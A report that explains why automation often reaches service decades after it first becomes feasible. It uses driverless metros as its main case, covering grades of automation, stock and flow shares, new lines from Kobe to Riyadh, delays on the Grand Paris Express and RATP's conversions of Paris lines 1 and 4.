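# Why technical feasibility poorly predicts when automation is deployed

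## What counts as feasible, what counts as deployed, and how to measure the gap

Automation, the transfer of a task from a person to a machine, can lag decades behind the technology. Driverless trains have carried paying passengers since 1981, and airliners have landed automatically in passenger service since 1965, yet most metros still have drivers and every airliner still has pilots. People predicting when a trade will automate a task often start by asking whether a machine can do it yet, but these cases show that the answer can be a poor guide to timing.

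At the end of 2023, driverless lines made up only 11% of the world's metro length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). Based on difficulty alone, we would expect metro train driving to be automated before car driving, and quickly. A metro train follows one fixed path on its own track, at speeds the operator sets in advance, and control-centre staff can monitor it. A driverless car has to cope with pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists, any of whom may do something unexpected.

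### Two dates and the years between them

Automating a task is technically feasible once a working system has done the task, under stated conditions, without the human it would replace. Deployment is routine paid use of the system, measured as a share of all the places where the task is done. The deployment lag is the number of years between technical feasibility and a stated level of deployment.

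Feasibility depends as much on the operating conditions as on the task. A train that drives itself along a closed viaduct proves that automation works there, but it is much weaker evidence that automation would work on a main line with level crossings and freight traffic. *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023), published by EUG, the railways' users' group for Europe's shared train-control system, shows that by the end of 2023 European railways had agreed common principles for automatic trains with a driver aboard, while those for trains without one were still in development. Driverless trains therefore have no single date of feasibility, and the date for main lines is later than the one for metros.

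It is also easy to define the task too narrowly. An opinion piece in the science magazine Undark (2018) argues that the last few workers on trains have been hard to remove partly because drivers do more than drive. Someone who knows a route can catch small problems early. New York train operators, for example, often report an unusual sparkle ahead or a strange motion over a stretch of track. If the definition of the task leaves out this work, automation counts as feasible once a machine can start and stop the train. That makes the feasibility date earlier, and the lag before deployment longer, than if the work were included.

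Even once the task is defined, a forecaster can choose among several dates. RATP (2016), the operator of the Paris metro, traces its automated trains back to the 1950s. Automatic driving entered passenger service elsewhere in the 1960s, with staff still aboard. The first lines to run without staff aboard opened in Japan in 1981. Paris opened line 14, which RATP describes as the first large-capacity metro of this kind, in 1998. That was eleven years after RATP proposed it, even though it was a new line with no old equipment to work around.

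How long driverless metros took to deploy depends on the start and end points chosen, and several choices are reasonable. A lag therefore means little unless both points are stated. Line 14 came some forty years after the first experiments and seventeen years after the Japanese lines. On UITP's yearly totals, driverless metros passed a tenth of world metro length about forty-one years after the Japanese lines, and they have not yet reached half.

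### The grades of automation

Railways have an international scale for how much of the driver's work a system does, running from GoA0 to GoA4 (GoA stands for grade of automation). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set it out function by function in *Railway applications* (2005), a preliminary safety specification for driverless urban lines. The grades also appear in the IEC's current standard for metro control systems, *Railway applications* (2025). The table below combines the 2005 list with the simpler one in UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2019).

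| Grade | Who starts the train | Who drives and stops it | Who watches the track | Who works the doors | Who handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver, while the system keeps trains apart and partly supervises speed | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| GoA2 | System, once the driver has made sure it is safe to leave | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
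| GoA3 | System, once the attendant has made sure it is safe to leave | System | System | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | System | System | System | System | System, control-centre staff, or both |

GoA2 confuses outsiders more often than any other grade. The train accelerates, runs and brakes by itself, but a driver in the cab works the doors, authorises departure and handles problems. According to RATP, 90% of the Paris metro ran this way in 2016. Passengers and engineers could reasonably call those trains automatic, but the trains needed as many drivers as before.

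Moving from GoA2 to GoA3 takes the driver out of the cab, and the main difficulty is replacing the driver's watch over the track. A metro system rarely needs to recognise a person on the rails, because the operator can keep people off them, usually with platform screen doors, which are barriers at the platform edge that open only when a train is in place. The alternative is to install sensors that detect an intruder on the track. Much of the equipment that makes a metro driverless is therefore in the stations. GoA3 still requires an attendant on every train, so only GoA4 gives the full saving in on-board staff.

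Details of the definitions affect the count. Equipment may perform functions that the IEC's list assigns to staff, so a grade is a minimum. A GoA4 train may carry railway employees, but EUG's version of the scale requires that nobody aboard be competent to operate the train. The grade can also change during a journey. Under EUG's rules, a GoA4 train reverts to GoA2 if a member of staff takes over the driving, or to GoA1 if only manual driving remains available. UITP's 2018 count covered lines designed to run without staff aboard, which is close to deployment but doesn't show how the trains were actually staffed.

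The IEC left each transport authority to decide, together with whoever has jurisdiction over it, which hazards are tolerable. A place on the scale therefore doesn't amount to permission, and two cities could buy identical equipment and lawfully run it at different grades.

### Stock share and flow share

How widely a technology appears to be deployed depends on the denominator. According to UITP, 30% of cities with a metro had at least one driverless line at the end of 2023, but such lines made up 14% of all metro lines, 11% of length and 9% of cars. The cities figure overstates automation because a single short line is enough to count a whole city.

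A second choice, between measuring stock share and flow share, matters more for forecasting. The stock share is the automated part of everything in use. The flow share is the automated part of what operators newly added in a given period. Suppose a railway has 1,000 trains, none of them automatic, and replaces 25 each year because a train lasts 40 years. If it decides that every new train will be automatic, the flow share jumps to 100%, but the stock share rises by only 2.5 percentage points a year and takes 20 years to reach half.

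As long as the fleet stays the same size and the railway retires its oldest trains first, the rule is simple:

stock share after *t* years = flow share × *t* ÷ service life

With a flow share of 50%, the same railway needs 40 years to make half its fleet automatic. The automatic share rises faster if the fleet is growing. If all replacements are automatic and the railway buys another 25 automatic trains a year, the share after the first year is 50 in 1,025, or nearly 5%, instead of 2.5%.

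The example contains no union, no regulator and no doubts about the technology, yet the lag is still two decades. A low stock share decades after feasibility is therefore weak evidence that anyone resisted. The flow share is a better guide to what buyers currently think of the machine. UITP's totals imply that driverless metros accounted for about 32% of the net metro length added worldwide from 2021 to 2023, nearly three times their share of the stock.

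Waiting to replace equipment can explain only twenty or forty years of delay, depending on how long the equipment lasts. If owners have renewed everything at least once and there is still a driver in the cab, the further delay must have another cause.

### Scales of readiness and estimates of potential

Engineers have a formal scale for feasibility called technology readiness levels, which NASA introduced in the 1970s, when researchers and mission planners kept disagreeing about how much proof a new technology needed. *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) describes how the scale grew from seven levels to nine and spread into defence, oil and gas, and consumer electronics. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the actual system has worked in operation.

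The levels are useful for the purpose NASA gave them, and low scores are associated with late and over-budget engineering projects. But they rate one component at a time, and a systems engineer at Alstom, the French engineering company, told Olechowski and her co-authors that a technology is not ready unless it integrates with what is around it. This limitation is serious for a retrofit, which automates a line, vehicle or workplace designed for human operation, because what is around the new system may be a century old.

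The levels also stop where deployment starts. The Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that they cover how thoroughly engineers have tested a technology and leave out market considerations and commercial risk. On any sensible reading, the driverless metro reached level 9, the top score, in the early 1980s. It has stayed there while its share of the world's metro length has grown from almost nothing to a ninth. Because the score was constant throughout that growth, it cannot explain when driverless metros were deployed.

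The U.S. Department of Energy found the same gap in energy technologies and built a companion scale, *Adoption Readiness Levels*. Assessors rate 17 risks in four groups: whether the product does what buyers need at a price they will pay, whether demand exists and how established firms will react, whether the inputs are available, and whether society and regulators will allow it, which the department calls licence to operate. A technology can score 9 for technological readiness and still score poorly on any of these.

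Estimates of how much work machines could take over can be misread in the same way, on a larger scale. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, assessed the feasibility of automating individual work activities. It estimated that companies could automate almost half of the activities people are paid to do worldwide by adapting technology that had already been demonstrated. Workers earned almost $16 trillion a year for those activities. The institute also estimated that fewer than 5% of occupations could be automated completely, while in about 60% of occupations at least 30% of the activities could be automated.

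Many readers took these figures for a forecast about jobs. The headline of the World Economic Forum's *Nearly half of current jobs could be automated by 2055* (2017) replaced "activities" with "jobs", which is a large change given the 5% figure. The article itself referred to work, and included the caveat that politics and public sentiment could delay the date by up to 20 years. That is longer than the time between the first driverless metro and line 14.

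The 2017 figure is out of date because it rested on the technology of its day. McKinsey Global Institute's later study, *Agents, robots, and us*, estimates that 57% of current US work hours could technically be automated. That estimate counts capabilities that have worked only in a laboratory, which is a looser test than requiring a system that has done the actual task. McKinsey's researchers say that the number is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades. They point out that only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud in 2023, although the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

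### Suspected causes of the lag

Four explanations come up again and again.

- Unions may use strikes, bargaining and lobbying to keep staff whom the machine would replace.
- Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, may fall on the operator or the manufacturer when no human was in control, and either may prefer to keep a human there.
- Certification, a regulator's formal finding that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may take years or demand more of a machine than of a person.
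- Infrastructure cost may put automation out of reach where the machine needs new signals, vehicles or barriers before it can work at all.

The rival view is that most of the delay can be explained without blaming anyone, because buyers wait when automation does not pay. Converting an existing metro line requires new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and protection along every platform. *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, in International Railway Journal, reports UITP's claim that the owner can recover that investment within a decade if the work coincides with the end of the old equipment's life. UITP has an interest in promoting metros, so ten years may be optimistic. Even if the claim is right, an owner whose signals have twenty good years left has a strong reason to delay conversion until they need replacing. In its report for 2018, UITP expected conversions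 to supply only about 7% of the coming growth in driverless metros, and attributed the low share to the difficulty of converting a line while trains are running on it.

The infrastructure-cost explanation and the rival view both concern money, but they disagree about whether the cost is an obstacle to a worthwhile project or a sign that the project is not yet worthwhile. This matters for policy because a grant would be justified in the first case but wasted in the second.

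The causes of delay also can't be added up as if each contributed its own few years. At any moment, one requirement is usually the binding constraint that sets the deployment date, and easing any other changes nothing. For example, if a union drops its objections to a driverless line but the regulator has yet to approve the system, the line opens no sooner.

The explanations predict different patterns. If the economics of replacement determine when lines are automated, cities should build new lines without drivers and convert old ones when the signals and trains wear out. If unions determine the timing, drivers should remain even on new equipment that doesn't need them, and the delay should depend more on the union's strength than on the line's age. If certification is the bottleneck, a burst of openings should follow soon after a regulator changes its rules. New metro lines are the natural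 place to begin, because the owner has no old equipment to write off and, often, no existing drivers to displace.

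## New metro lines built without drivers, from Kobe in 1981 to Riyadh

A city building a new metro line has to buy track, signals, trains and stations whether or not the trains will have drivers. Running the line at GoA4 changes the specifications for these purchases more than it adds new ones.

### The equipment of a driverless line

A GoA4 line needs a substitute for everything that the driver of a GoA2 train still does.

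Tunnels and viaducts keep people off most of the track, so the platform edge is the main place that needs watching. At the end of 2018, according to UITP, 77% of stations on driverless lines had platform screen doors, as did 87% of those built in the previous decade. Track intrusion detection instead uses sensors along the platform to stop approaching trains when a person or object falls onto the rails. Sensors are easier to fit than doors, but they only react after someone has fallen, and false alarms also stop the service.

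The trains also need continuous control. Older signalling registers only which section of track a train occupies. With communications-based train control (CBTC), each train calculates its own position, corrects the estimate as it passes beacons fixed to the track, and reports it by radio. Trackside computers work out how far the train can safely go, and its onboard computer brakes in time to stop before that point. CBTC controlled 72% of the total length of driverless lines in 2018. The rest, mostly older lines, used earlier methods.

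A driverless train has to stop with its doors precisely opposite the platform doors. Both sets must open together, and the system must confirm that both have closed before the train leaves. Sensors and cameras check for a trapped coat or bag, replacing the driver's final look along the platform.

Breakdowns are harder to handle without a driver, who could walk back through the train and free a jammed door. Staff in the control centre need remote commands to restart equipment, hold or release doors, and bring a disabled train slowly to the next station. If that fails, someone has to travel to the train and drive it by hand. The operator also needs an evacuation plan that works with no employee aboard. Staff must be able to see and talk to the passengers, cut the power, stop trains on the neighbouring track, and guide people along a walkway to an exit.

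Driverless operation takes a lot of hardware. Line 15 South, a 33 km driverless line under construction in the Paris suburbs, needs more than 1,200 beacons and 5,200 cameras, according to Construction BTP's *Les raisons pour lesquelles l’ouverture de la ligne 15 sud est encore* (2026). Technical rooms take up to half the volume of some stations, although they also house the power supply and ventilation that any deep metro requires.

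### Why a new line can include it cheaply

Much of the equipment a driverless line needs is also useful on a line with drivers. China, for example, made communications-based train control (CBTC) mandatory for metro signalling while its suppliers were still selling GoA2 systems, which keep a driver in the cab. On a new line, going driverless therefore adds mainly the cost of platform doors, remote controls and extra testing. Architects can include the doors in the station designs from the start, and engineers can test trains at any hour because there are no passengers yet. On a working line, this work has to fit into a few hours each night.

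Driverless lines have extra costs, but they also save money. The trains need no cab, and the operator can run short, frequent trains instead of long, infrequent ones without needing more drivers. Short trains need only short platforms, which saves money because stations are among the most expensive parts of a metro to excavate.

Buyers do not always cite wages as their main reason for choosing driverless trains. Stéphane Maillet, an engineering head at Île-de-France Mobilités, the Paris region's transport authority, says the choice depends mainly on a line's operational complexity and the capacity it needs. He was one of more than thirty people interviewed for *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, the branch of the Paris operator that runs networks elsewhere. The study describes driverless operation as increasingly the baseline choice for new lines.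 RATP Dev sells driverless operation, so this claim needs checking against what cities have built.

### Kobe, Lille and Vancouver

The first driverless lines were built under favourable conditions. Kobe's Port Liner, which opened in 1981, ran small rubber-tyred trains along a viaduct to an artificial island. Lille followed in 1983 with two-car trains and platform screen doors. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened in 1985, had steel wheels and open platforms, and used intrusion detection instead of platform doors. Neither Lille nor Vancouver had a metro before, so neither had metro drivers to displace. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, also had no drivers but kept an attendant on each train.

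Running small trains without drivers on new routes did not give a large city all the evidence it would want before ordering a driverless line for its busiest corridor. Paris line 14 provided that evidence in 1998. Driverless metros passed a tenth of world metro length about 24 years after line 14 opened and 41 years after Kobe's line opened. By 2018, three-quarters of driverless length carried medium- or high-capacity trains, which have room for at least 300 passengers.

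### Growth since 2000

UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* reports that the world had 205 km of driverless metro lines in 2000 and 2,279 km at the end of 2023, when sixty cities had at least one such line. The table compares the driverless length with the length of all metros, and the shares are calculated from UITP's yearly totals.

| End of year | Driverless km | All metro km | Stock share | Flow share since the row above |
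|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 497 | 9,512 | 5% | |
| 2013 | 662 | 10,922 | 6% | 12% |
| 2020 | 1,277 | 17,292 | 7% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,279 | 20,453 | 11% | 32% |

Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, cities added 3,161 km of metro, and driverless length rose by 1,002 km, about a third as much. This ratio slightly overstates the share of new metro that builders chose to make driverless, because converting an old line adds driverless length without adding any metro. If conversions supplied 7% of the driverless growth, as UITP expected in its 2018 report, the ratio without them would be just under 30%. But the 3,161 km also includes extensions to lines that already have drivers, where the city had little real choice, and this lowers the ratio.

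A second count involving UITP shows the same trend but a lower total. Rollingstock World reports that UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger found 1,686 km of driverless line in 2023, or 9% of all metro length. The gap may be due to older data, since both numbers are close to UITP's own for the end of 2021 (1,720 km and 9%), or to different rules about which small systems count as metros.

The rate in the 2010s is the more surprising one in the table. Nine-tenths of the metro length added between 2010 and 2020 had drivers, even though driverless trains had been running for thirty years and are cheapest on new lines. Old equipment cannot explain this, and the theory that cities automate whenever they start afresh fits the 2020s much better than the 2010s.

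### China and the Gulf

Most of the explanation lies in China, which built more than two-thirds of the metro length that opened worldwide between 2010 and 2023. Its driverless lines grew from about 4 km in 2012, 0.6% of the world total, to roughly 730 km by the end of 2023, or 32%. But its whole network grew by some 6,800 km over those eleven years, so only about 11% of what it added was driverless, compared with about 30% in the rest of the world. These are estimates from rounded percentages, but rounding can't account for a difference this large.

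Chinese cities were therefore building metro lines quickly but with drivers, while cities elsewhere were already choosing driverless trains for a substantial part of their new track. One likely reason is the limited domestic supply of driverless technology. According to UITP's 2018 report, five Chinese firms were selling CBTC for trains with drivers at the time, and the country's first driverless line using domestic technology opened only in December 2017, in Beijing. The government had reserved radio frequencies for metro signalling and commissioned universities to write common specifications so that equipment from different firms would work together. Once a domestic product existed, Chinese cities planned 37 more driverless lines for the following five years.

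Foreign suppliers could have sold China a driverless system at any time, so it is hard to blame this delay on feasibility. However, because China wanted its own industry to supply the equipment, the date that mattered was 2017, which a forecaster watching Kobe or Paris would have missed. Bačić reports in *China*, a Railway Gazette article, that the number of driverless lines in the country is still rising quickly as cities seek more capacity by running trains more often.

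Dubai's first metro, which opened in 2009, was driverless, and so was Doha's, which opened later. Riyadh's network, also driverless, has six lines and 85 stations over 176 km, and Gulf News' *List* ranks it as the longest driverless metro in the world. UITP dates the opening of the six lines to 2025. At the end of 2023 the Middle East and North Africa had about 160 km of driverless metro, so Riyadh more than doubled the region's total. Lille, with 45 km, was by then the only European city in the world's top ten, and UITP expected it to drop out.

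RATP Dev puts the latest world total for driverless metro lines at over 2,300 km. Its rounded regional figures for 2025, including 1,000 km in China, add up to 2,375 km. That is probably low by UITP's counting rules, because adding Riyadh alone to UITP's 2023 figure gives about 2,455 km.

Building new driverless lines raises the driverless share of the world's metros only slowly. Cities added about 1,050 km of metro a year from 2021 to 2023. If they keep up that pace and a third of the new length is driverless, only about 20% of the world's metro length will be driverless by the end of 2038. Even if every new kilometre were driverless, the driverless share would take some fifteen years to reach half. To reach half sooner, cities would have to convert existing lines.

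### How well lists of approved projects predicted growth

UITP has a mixed record of forecasting new metro lines, even though metros are slow to build and their owners announce them years ahead, so anyone can add up the approved projects and their opening dates.

International Railway Journal reported a 2016 forecast of 2,200 km of driverless metro by 2025. The worldwide total passed that length during 2023, about two years early.

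UITP based its next forecast, in its report for 2018, on published information about confirmed projects. It predicted a further 2,000 km of driverless lines within five years, which would triple the total by 2023. The actual increase was about 1,330 km, or two-thirds of the prediction. This comparison is approximate because UITP has since cut its figure for the 2018 total from 1,026 km to 953 km. UITP also expected driverless lines to make up 48% of new metro length by 2022, but they made up about 28% of the length added that year.

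China accounts for most of the shortfall. UITP expected it to have over 1,200 km by 2023, about 470 km more than it had. Even RATP Dev's figure for 2025, 1,000 km, is below what UITP expected for 2023.

The two results are compatible because a forecast based on a list of approved projects leaves out those that cities approve later and assumes that the listed projects will open on time. Over nine years, the missing projects can outweigh the delays, particularly when a country as large as China changes its policy in the second year. Over five years, few new projects have time to go from approval to opening, so delays have the larger effect and the forecast is too high. UITP's 2018 report also predicted 3,800 km by 2028. At the pace of 2021 to 2023, the total would reach about 3,950 km by the end of 2028, so forecasts from the same list may prove too high for five years ahead and about right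 for ten.

The current forecasts need the same scrutiny. UITP and Roland Berger expect more than 3,400 km of automated metro lines by 2030. They reach that figure by adding the 1,751 km from about 50 projects now under way to the lines already open, which assumes every project finishes on time. RATP Dev cites a projection that the total will double by 2030, to more than 4,600 km.

### Line 18: working trains and no passengers

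The Grand Paris Express shows how an opening date can slip even when a line is nearly finished. It consists of four driverless lines, 15 to 18, with about 200 km of track around Paris. The Société des grands projets, a public body, is building it for Île-de-France Mobilités. Line 18 is due to open first, with a section of four stations between Massy-Palaiseau and Christ de Saclay, south of the city.

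Test runs on Line 18 began in December 2025, according to Sortir à Paris. By late November 2026 the stations were finished and trains had been running empty for months, but there was still no firm date for opening the line to passengers (Jonniaux 2026, *Ligne 18 : mauvaise nouvelle pour le nouveau métro du Grand Paris Express*).

Several steps separate a train that runs from a line that opens. A contract notice from the builder in TED (2026), the European Union's register of public tenders, gives an idea of them for the Grand Paris Express. The supplier has to test its equipment on site, take part in tests of the whole system, stand by during trial running, and train the staff who will take over. Société des grands projets' *Conseil de surveillance du jeudi 25 juin 2026* (2026) set out the final steps for line 18:

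1. On 30 September the builder would hand over technical management of the line.
2. For two months Keolis, the future operator, and RATP Infrastructure, which will maintain the line, would carry out trial running without passengers.
3. The project would obtain the required safety authorisations.
4. The line would open from 30 November.

That timetable was already a postponement, because the region had been expecting an October opening. The builder said its calendar had not changed since 2018, while Batiactu's *Grand Paris express : les premières mises en service à nouveau reportées* (2026) described the new date as a delay of a few weeks. Both descriptions are defensible. In 2018 the transport minister promised the section by 2027 at the latest, and the parties later agreed on 2026, as CCI Business Grand Paris' *Le tronçon Massy-Saclay de la ligne 18 avancé à 2026* explains. A forecaster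 relying on the October date would have been wrong, even though the new date was still a year ahead of the 2018 deadline.

Paperwork appears to have caused the first postponement. In May 2026 Le Bonbon, a lifestyle site, reported that the builder and the future operators were struggling to exchange final maintenance plans and technical documentation. In a post, a political group in the regional council also blamed late transfers of data. The group is not neutral, because it was publicising pressure from Valérie Pécresse, the region's president, who is on the side of the builder's client. The explanation is still plausible, since a maintainer can hardly take responsibility for equipment without the documents that describe it.

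The handover then moved to 13 October, and the possible opening to mid-December. According to an Agence France-Presse report published by Le Courrier du Vietnam as *mises en service des futures lignes de métro 16 et 17 retardées* (2026), the opening depended on successful trial running by Keolis. Île-de-France Mobilités added that it would make sure everything worked before accepting the transfer to the operator. In July, France's transport regulator, the Autorité de régulation des transports (2026), noted that RATP was due to take over the section without having agreed its full payment with the transport authority. There is no evidence that this dispute moved the date.

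In November Pécresse warned that the December opening was at risk, according to Batiweb's *Grand Paris Express : l'ouverture de la ligne 18 retardée ?* This latest delay came during the weeks set aside for trial running, and its cause is less clear than the cause of the first.

On the sister lines, automation itself is a documented cause of delay. Line 15 South was originally due in 2020, but in June 2026 its builder, Société des grands projets, postponed it for the fifth time, to autumn 2027. It blamed slow progress in connecting up 16 stations and in installing train-control equipment in the tunnels, which must be in place before system tests can begin. Some 800 companies are working on the line, and Construction BTP reports that the builder took some of the integration work away from contractors it considered incapable of doing it.

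Using drivers would not have avoided all of this, because a GoA2 line on the same route would also have needed modern train control, station systems, a handover and trial running. The possible causes named at the start of this report don't fit well either. The lines are new, so they have no existing drivers whose jobs a union could defend, and the money for the equipment was committed long ago. Line 18 still needed safety authorisation, but the known delays arose earlier, in getting many suppliers' equipment to work as one system and then persuading another organisation to accept it.

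Those delays can also spread from one line to another. In February 2025 the Société des grands projets (2025) said that because lines 15, 16 and 17 share one automatic driving system, lines 16 and 17 would have to open about six months after line 15 South. When line 15 South slipped that year, the other two slipped with it. In September 2026, after a further study with the automation suppliers, the builder postponed the opening of the first sections of lines 16 and 17 by another year, to autumn 2028. A forecaster who treats the three opening dates as independent, expecting an early one to make up for a late one, will be too confident in the overall forecast.

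## Paris: converting busy metro lines one at a time

Paris, which has also converted old lines, is the clearest test of how well feasibility predicts deployment. RATP has had trains that drive themselves since the 1950s, and since 1998 it has run trains with and without drivers on the same network.

### From a shuttle in 1952 to line 4 in 2023

In April 1952 a self-driving train began carrying passengers along a 770-metre shuttle track. It was an early GoA2 train, as a driver stayed in the cab. The driver often invited a passenger to press the start button. The trial ended in 1956, and RATP equipped no other line for automatic driving until 1966 because it lacked the money.

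Automation then spread quickly, and by 1979 trains drove themselves with staff aboard on 90% of the network, according to RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026). Most lines still run this way, although the driverless line 14 opened in 1998.

Line 14 also gave RATP a way to convert the older lines. Dunant (2008), who ran the line, explains in *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14* that its control system could handle driverless and driven trains on the same track, and calls this feature very complex. It let RATP replace drivers one train at a time instead of closing a line to convert it.

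RATP has now done this twice, on its two busiest lines.

| | Line 1 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to convert | 2005 | 2013 |
| Main signalling contract | 2005 | 2015 |
| First driverless trains with passengers | November 2011 | September 2022 |
| Last trains with drivers | End of 2012 | December 2023 |
| Length | 16.6 km | 14 km |
| Driverless trains | 49 | 52 |
| Platform door units | 954 | 1,062 |
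| Reported cost | About €600 million | About €480 million |

The figures for line 1 come mainly from Railway Technology and those for line 4 from Railway Gazette. The two costs use prices from different years and may not cover the same work.

### How RATP converts a line while it runs

Each night shift on line 1 had about three hours on the track, and ordinary maintenance had to continue during the same hours, according to *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line* (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012), a presentation by RATP's engineers. The engineers had to coordinate about 100 work sites on a typical night. RATP puts the total for the project at 13,500 work sites.

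Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a progress report by RATP, gives the dates for each part of the work, which went roughly in the following order.

1. **Prepare the platforms.** RATP finished raising the platforms in November 2010 and fitting the doors in April 2011. The builders worked to the nearest centimetre and the door manufacturer to the nearest millimetre, so the engineers had to design a bracket to join the two. On line 4, RATP made sure that each door worked by the morning after its installation.
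2. **Replace the control equipment under the existing trains.** A new control centre opened in May 2010 with software for driven trains only. RATP also installed new interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. In November 2011 the control centre switched to software that could manage both kinds of train.
3. **Mix the trains.** Driverless trains started running among the driven ones that month. The plan was to begin with eight and add two a month, but by March 2012 there were already 22.
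4. **Withdraw the drivers by time of day.** RATP planned to go fully driverless at night from March 2012, at weekends from July and at all times from December. Line 4 followed the same pattern, with evenings and weekends in May 2023 and the rest of the week in December.

The mixed period created hazards that neither a conventional line nor a driverless one has. Drivers, for instance, had to walk across the depot to their trains while trains with nobody aboard moved around them. The system braked automatically in any situation it could not interpret, and control-centre staff had orders to cut the power if in doubt. Fourtune and colleagues counted more than 165 risks the project had to resolve. The safety standard required the system to do better than a driver in every respect, so the engineers first had to analyse every safety task a driver performed.

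RATP says neither conversion caused major interruptions, which seems fair, but passengers noticed the mixed period. In November 2011, peak-hour service on line 1 fell to about 79% of planned trains. It recovered to 91% by the fourth week of January, close to the level of the previous two years.

The first driverless trains on line 1 also arrived about a year late. In 2008 Dunant had expected them in the second half of 2010. *The automation of a metro line in 8 questions*, from the regional transport authority Île-de-France Mobilités, gives about ten years as the normal time to convert a working line. The authority notes that trains and electronics can be ready within a few years. The rest of the time goes on work that even perfect software wouldn't shorten: strengthening platforms, enlarging equipment rooms, adding emergency exits and adapting the power supply.

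### How much automation added to the cost of line 1

RATP itself financed the €600 million conversion of line 1. It said this was only 4% more than the cost of replacing the line's existing equipment, according to ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today* (2012). By that estimate, renewal alone would have cost about €577 million, and automation added about €23 million.

Much of line 1's equipment was due for replacement. The signalling dated from 1956, the interlocking from 1964, the control centre from 1967 and the automatic driving system from 1972. The line's trains were still usable, but RATP moved them to line 4, whose trains did need replacing, so it would have had to buy a fleet for one of the two lines even without automation. Dunant adds that control systems for driven trains had become so sophisticated that they cost nearly as much as full automation.

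Still, 4% is probably too low. If the €23 million had paid only for the 954 platform door units, each would have cost about €24,000, with nothing left for strengthening the platforms. The €23 million is also less than the likely overrun, since Fourtune and colleagues expected the project to finish about 5% over budget.

The expected payback also suggests that automation added more than €23 million to the cost. RATP's engineers wrote that the added investment would pay for itself in less than ten years. Line 1 had about 300 drivers, and Dunant expected around 60 supervisors to replace them. If each of the 240 posts saved had cost €50,000 a year (an illustrative assumption), RATP would have saved €12 million a year and recovered €23 million in about two years. A ten-year payback would imply an added cost of about €120 million, or 25% on top of the renewal. RATP may have reached 4% by counting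 the platform doors as a safety improvement that the line needed anyway.

Automation was worthwhile at either figure, but only because of the timing. If RATP had replaced equipment that still worked just to remove the drivers, the whole €600 million would have been a cost of automation, and savings of €12 million a year would have taken fifty years to recover it. Because RATP waited until the equipment wore out, the payback period was between two and ten years. So the fact that line 1 still had drivers in 1998, when line 14 already ran without them, is poor evidence that anyone was obstructing automation.

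### The settlement with the drivers

RATP had already tried to get drivers to accept automation on line 14. Nobody stood to lose a post there because the line was new, but drivers were central to the company. Management recruited drivers from other lines to supervise the trains from the control centre and promoted them to a higher grade. During testing, engineers had struggled to get the trains running smoothly, and Dunant recalls that the former drivers solved most of the problems within days.

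Automating line 1 meant that about 300 people would lose their existing jobs. RATP signed an agreement on the conversion in 2007, and Fourtune and colleagues say that the company decided on the scheme only after it had solved the social issues. The dates don't quite fit that account, because the transport authority approved the scheme and Siemens won its contract in 2005. Management and unions may have agreed on the principle first and negotiated the details later.

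The drivers could choose between tailored career development, work on other lines and a job on the automated system. Dunant expected some to become supervisors and the rest to move to other lines, which was possible because services were growing across the network. RATP also reduced the number of long-serving drivers affected. By February 2012, 95% of the drivers on line 1 had only recently qualified, and the company planned to transfer them gradually as the driverless trains arrived.

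The conversion does not appear to have led to a strike. RATP's 2012 progress report credits three agreements and two amendments with keeping the service running, although it mentions tensions among staff when they had to work around software faults. Large strikes hit Paris transport in 2007, the year of the agreement, but Dunant attributes them to a national pension reform. All of this is management's account, and the unions might describe the period differently.

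A strike can still stop a driverless line. If half the drivers on an ordinary line walk out, about half the trains still run. A driverless line can run a full service with a few people in the control centre, but no trains run if nearly all the supervisors refuse to work. Dunant said in 2008 that a strike had never stopped line 14, which he put down to good relations with the supervisors.

Once work on line 1 had begun, labour does not appear to have determined how long the conversion took. The agreement was in place four years before the first driverless train carried passengers, and work on the doors, signalling and software took all of that time. Unions could still have influenced how many lines RATP tried to convert.

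### The alleged deal to automate one line at a time

A report attributed to the French business magazine Capital claims that RATP had a plan for full automation as early as 1986, but that its managers later decided it suited them to go slowly. For thirty years they supposedly kept an unwritten agreement with the unions to automate no more than one line at a time. They are also said to have inflated the cost of automation by combining it with other work, such as new trains and station tiles.

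The dissertation *Les rapports exploitation-maintenance et la gestion de l'innovation technologique à la RATP* describes two competing projects for full automation, one of which became line 14, and considers whether RATP might go on to transform the existing network. This shows that RATP was exploring the idea early on, but not that it planned to convert every line.

RATP did combine automation with other work on line 1, including renovating 17 stations and renewing the track and power supply. This makes €600 million a misleading price for automation. But RATP itself put the extra cost at only 4%, so it was probably not trying to make automation look expensive.

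The evidence for the deal itself is much weaker. The circulating version doesn't name a union or anyone who took part. Dunant's talk, the engineers' presentation and RATP's 2026 brochure don't mention such an agreement, and there is no union reply.

The order of events is consistent with a deal. RATP and the transport authority chose to convert line 4 in 2013, just after line 1 was finished. The authority voted to automate line 13 in December 2022, a year before line 4 was complete, but RATP did not plan to invite bids for the technology until February 2024. Drivers also had the influence to obtain such a promise. In *Conducteur electrique*, the sociologist Robin Foot describes them as pivotal in the company's system of grades and pay.

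But RATP had other reasons to convert one line at a time. Up to 100 of its engineers worked on integrating the systems for line 1, and they could not easily have run a second project at the same time. RATP also used lessons from line 1 when fitting doors on line 4. The deal is plausible, but a forecaster should not treat it as established until someone who was party to it confirms it on the record.

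### The plan for further lines

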